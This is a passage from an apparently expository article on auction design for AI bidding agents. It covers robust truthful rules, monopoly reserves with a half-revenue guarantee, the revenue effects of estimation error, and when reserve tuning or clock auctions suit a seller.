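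The safety explanation has to be true. A seller profits when agents bid more, so a careful client has reason to distrust a seller's advice on bidding. In a second-price auction, it is true that a bid determines whether the agent wins but not what it pays. In a first-price auction this would be false, and an agent that believed the claim might bid away its client's whole profit. Under the standard wording, the explanation does not help newer models that already bid within cents of their value.

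### Rules that stay truthful when the estimate is wrong

A seller may still want to use past bids, for example to learn how much bidders value an item. It can do so with a rule that never rewards lying, however poor its estimate. Sheng and Guo prove that their correlation-based advertising auction has this property. Two features of the rule are enough:

1. Raising its own bid can never turn an advertiser's win into a loss.
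2. The winner pays the lowest bid with which it would still have won.

As in a second-price auction, an advertiser therefore can't gain by bidding above or below its value. Both features hold even if the platform's estimate of the advertisers' values is wrong. But the proof requires that estimate to be a multivariate normal distribution in which no two advertisers' values are negatively related once the others are known. Sheng and Guo designed their neural network to produce only distributions of this kind.

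Bidding truthfully is still a bidder's best strategy in a second-price auction with a badly chosen reserve, as long as the bidder's own bids don't determine that reserve. Reporting truthfully is also still best under a Brier score with the wrong weight, if the reporter has no other stake. In a first-price auction, truthful bidding is not the best strategy.

The revenue loss from a wrong estimate can be large. When Sheng and Guo added 10 cents of noise to the estimated average bids in their four-brand market, the rule's lead over an auction that treats bids as independent fell from 6.4% to 2.5%. With 20 cents of noise, the rule earned 4.3% less than that auction and also fell behind a constant reserve. Errors in the estimated variance did less damage than 20 cents of noise. Halving the variance reduced the lead to 5.9%, and doubling it reduced the lead to 2.4%.

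They also prove an upper bound on the revenue lost, but it is too loose for planning. With their fitted estimates, the constant in the bound is about 300 times the average sensitivity of revenue they measured. A platform would learn more by testing its own rule on recent auctions.

The theorem is about incentives, so it doesn't guarantee that agents will bid truthfully. GPT-4o, for example, underbids in second-price auctions. Under the correlation-based rule, such a mistake can also change what a competent rival pays. In Sheng and Guo's two-brand example, each cent that one brand adds to its bid raises the estimate of the other's value by about 0.76 cents. If the first brand's agent underbids by 10 cents, the platform lowers its estimate for the second brand by 7.6 cents and may ask it for too low a price. Limiting how far one brand's bid can move the estimate of another's value reduces this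 effect, and Sheng and Guo report that it costs little or no revenue.

### A guaranteed share of the best revenue

A simpler rule can come with a guarantee about revenue as well as incentives. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2019) surveys rules that earn at least a fixed share of what the best possible mechanism would earn. Its first example is a second-price auction in which each bidder has its own reserve, set at the price that would earn most if that bidder were the only one. This monopoly price is the textbook reserve for that bidder's distribution.

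The revenue-maximising auction is more complicated when bidders' values follow different distributions. It converts each bid b into a virtual bid,

b − (1 − F(b)) ÷ f(b)

and sells to the highest virtual bid above zero, which may not be the highest actual bid. If the virtual bid never falls as the bid rises, the distribution is called regular. With independent bidders and regular distributions, the simple auction with monopoly reserves earns at least half as much as the optimal one.

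The proof uses the standard result that a truthful auction's expected revenue equals the average virtual bid of its winners, with unsold items counted as zero. The simple auction's winners have all met their reserves, so their virtual bids are never negative. The cases in which both auctions choose the same winner therefore contribute no more to the optimal auction's revenue than the simple auction's total revenue. When the winners differ, the optimal auction's winner has also met its reserve, so the simple auction's winner has to pay at least that rival's bid, which is at least the rival's virtual bid. These cases also contribute no more than the simple auction's total revenue, so the optimal revenue is at most twice that total.

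One half is the worst case, and the actual share is often much higher. Suppose one agent bids truthfully and the other bids 0.6 of its value, with both values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Treating the bids as values gives these results:

| Rule | Revenue | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal auction for these bids | 0.340 | 100% |
| Separate monopoly reserves of 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.329 | 97% |
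| Best common reserve, 0.40 | 0.311 | 92% |
| No reserve | 0.240 | 71% |

The optimal auction earns the last 3% by selling to the second agent whenever its bid is above 0.3 and no more than 0.2 below the first agent's. The first agent can therefore lose despite bidding more, which a seller might find hard to explain.

The guarantee assumes that the seller knows each distribution and that bidders follow their dominant strategy. If all agents bid half their value and the seller sets its reserve from the values, no bid clears the reserve and the seller earns nothing instead of the guaranteed half. The seller can restore the guarantee by using the distribution of bids, as long as the bids don't react to the reserve. The guaranteed revenue is then half of what a truthful auction could earn from those bids, which may be much less than clients would have paid.

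Regularity is also doubtful for older models whose bids cluster in two groups, because the drop in the hazard rate described earlier makes the virtual bid fall too.

With enough bidders, the seller hardly needs a reserve. If values are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and everyone bids truthfully, the textbook reserve adds 25% to revenue with two bidders, 6% with three and less than 1% with five. Two bidders with that reserve bring in 0.417, while three without any reserve bring in 0.5. Tang and Wang credit Bulow and Klemperer (1996) with the general result that a reserve's benefit becomes negligible in large auctions where bidders have similar, regular value distributions. Tang and Wang also show that a reserve can remain valuable when each bidder turns up only some of the time. Even then, attracting another bidder may be a better use of the seller's effort than modelling the ones it has.

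### What tuning can still add

Robust rules give up some revenue. In Sheng and Guo's advertising market, a constant reserve fitted to past bids earned about 3% more than the auction that theory prescribes for independent bidders. The theoretical rule used more detailed estimates, but it assumed independence, and the brands' bids were strongly correlated. The constant reserve avoided that assumption because it was chosen by its actual results.

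Simpler formats don't remove every systematic error. Gemini still left the clock auction more than a dollar early on average, and Claude Sonnet 5's exits depended on how the prompt described the clock. In a common-value auction, honest bidding isn't a dominant strategy, so bidders in a clock format have no obviously right time to exit. A platform that charges an entry fee has to learn how agents respond to it, because it can't find out what they will pay by explaining the fee more clearly.

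Tuning is also cheap to try if the seller already has the data. The two-agent illustration, in which values go up to $100 and agents bid 0.88 of their value, gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Lowering the reserve from $50 to $44 gains about $0.45 per auction, but loses about $0.33 if the agents have become truthful. Leaving aside the cost of collecting the bids, the change raises average revenue unless the chance that they have become truthful is above 57%. For small sellers, that cost decides whether tuning is worthwhile, because the gain is only about $22 a month with 50 auctions, compared with about $4,500 with 10,000.

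### Which conditions favour which approach

Judging by these numbers, tuning suits a platform that hosts its own agents, controls their prompts and runs thousands of auctions between updates. It can measure behaviour before each change and restore the old reserve if revenue falls. A mistake costs it a small part of one day's revenue.

A seller that receives bids from unknown models may have data on agents that have already left. It does better with a clock auction or a clearly explained second-price auction, and a reserve that doesn't depend on bidders making a particular error. A rule that needs no model of behaviour is also better when a mistake is hard to undo. A coordinator that assigns nursery places from one set of rankings a year can't give a child back a lost place after discovering that an agent misunderstood the rules. It should choose a strategy-proof mechanism, explain why honesty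 is safe, and test that explanation on several model families before anyone submits a ranking.

Penalties need similar caution. If a platform fines honest sellers because its fitted threshold is wrong, they may leave, and lowering the fine later may not bring them back. The platform could start with a small penalty and a wide margin for false complaints, and make the rule stricter only after checking actual listings.

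### Combining the approaches

A seller can start an ascending clock at a cautious reserve. Agents whose values are below the starting price stay out, and the rest face the same obvious choice as they would without a reserve. With $0.50 steps, starting at $20 instead of zero also saves each bidder up to 40 decisions. None of the clock experiments with language models described here included a reserve, so the seller would have to check that the starting price doesn't influence when agents leave.

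When a clock auction gets bidders to stay in until the price is close to their value, the seller gains little from adjusting the reserve for their behaviour. If GPT-4o drops out at about 97% of its value, as its average exit suggests, adjusting for the shortfall adds only about 0.05% to revenue in the two-agent illustration. The seller still has to estimate how values are distributed. Tang and Wang show how to do this from closing prices alone, which in a clock auction reflect the second-highest value.

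Suppose two agents bid in clock auctions that start at zero, and a quarter of the auctions close above $50. If the agents' values are independent and follow the same distribution, each value has a one-half chance of being above $50, since ½ × ½ = ¼. The seller can repeat this at other prices to recover the whole distribution, then use it to calculate a reserve. If the values are independent but follow different distributions, the seller will earn at least as much as this calculation predicts. Even when the distribution isn't regular, a suitable reserve guarantees at least 58.6% of the best revenue that any strategy-proof auction could guarantee from the same records.

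When the agents' clients respond to the same demand, the method's weakest assumption is that the agents' values are independent. In the example, the method predicts that at least one agent will meet a $50 reserve in 75% of auctions. If the two agents always had the same value, only 25% of auctions would sell at that price. A seller could test the assumption by running a small random sample of auctions as sealed second-price auctions, which reveal the highest bid as well as the second-highest. If the highest bids are lower than the method predicts, and the agents in the sample bid close to their values, the clock should start at a lower price.
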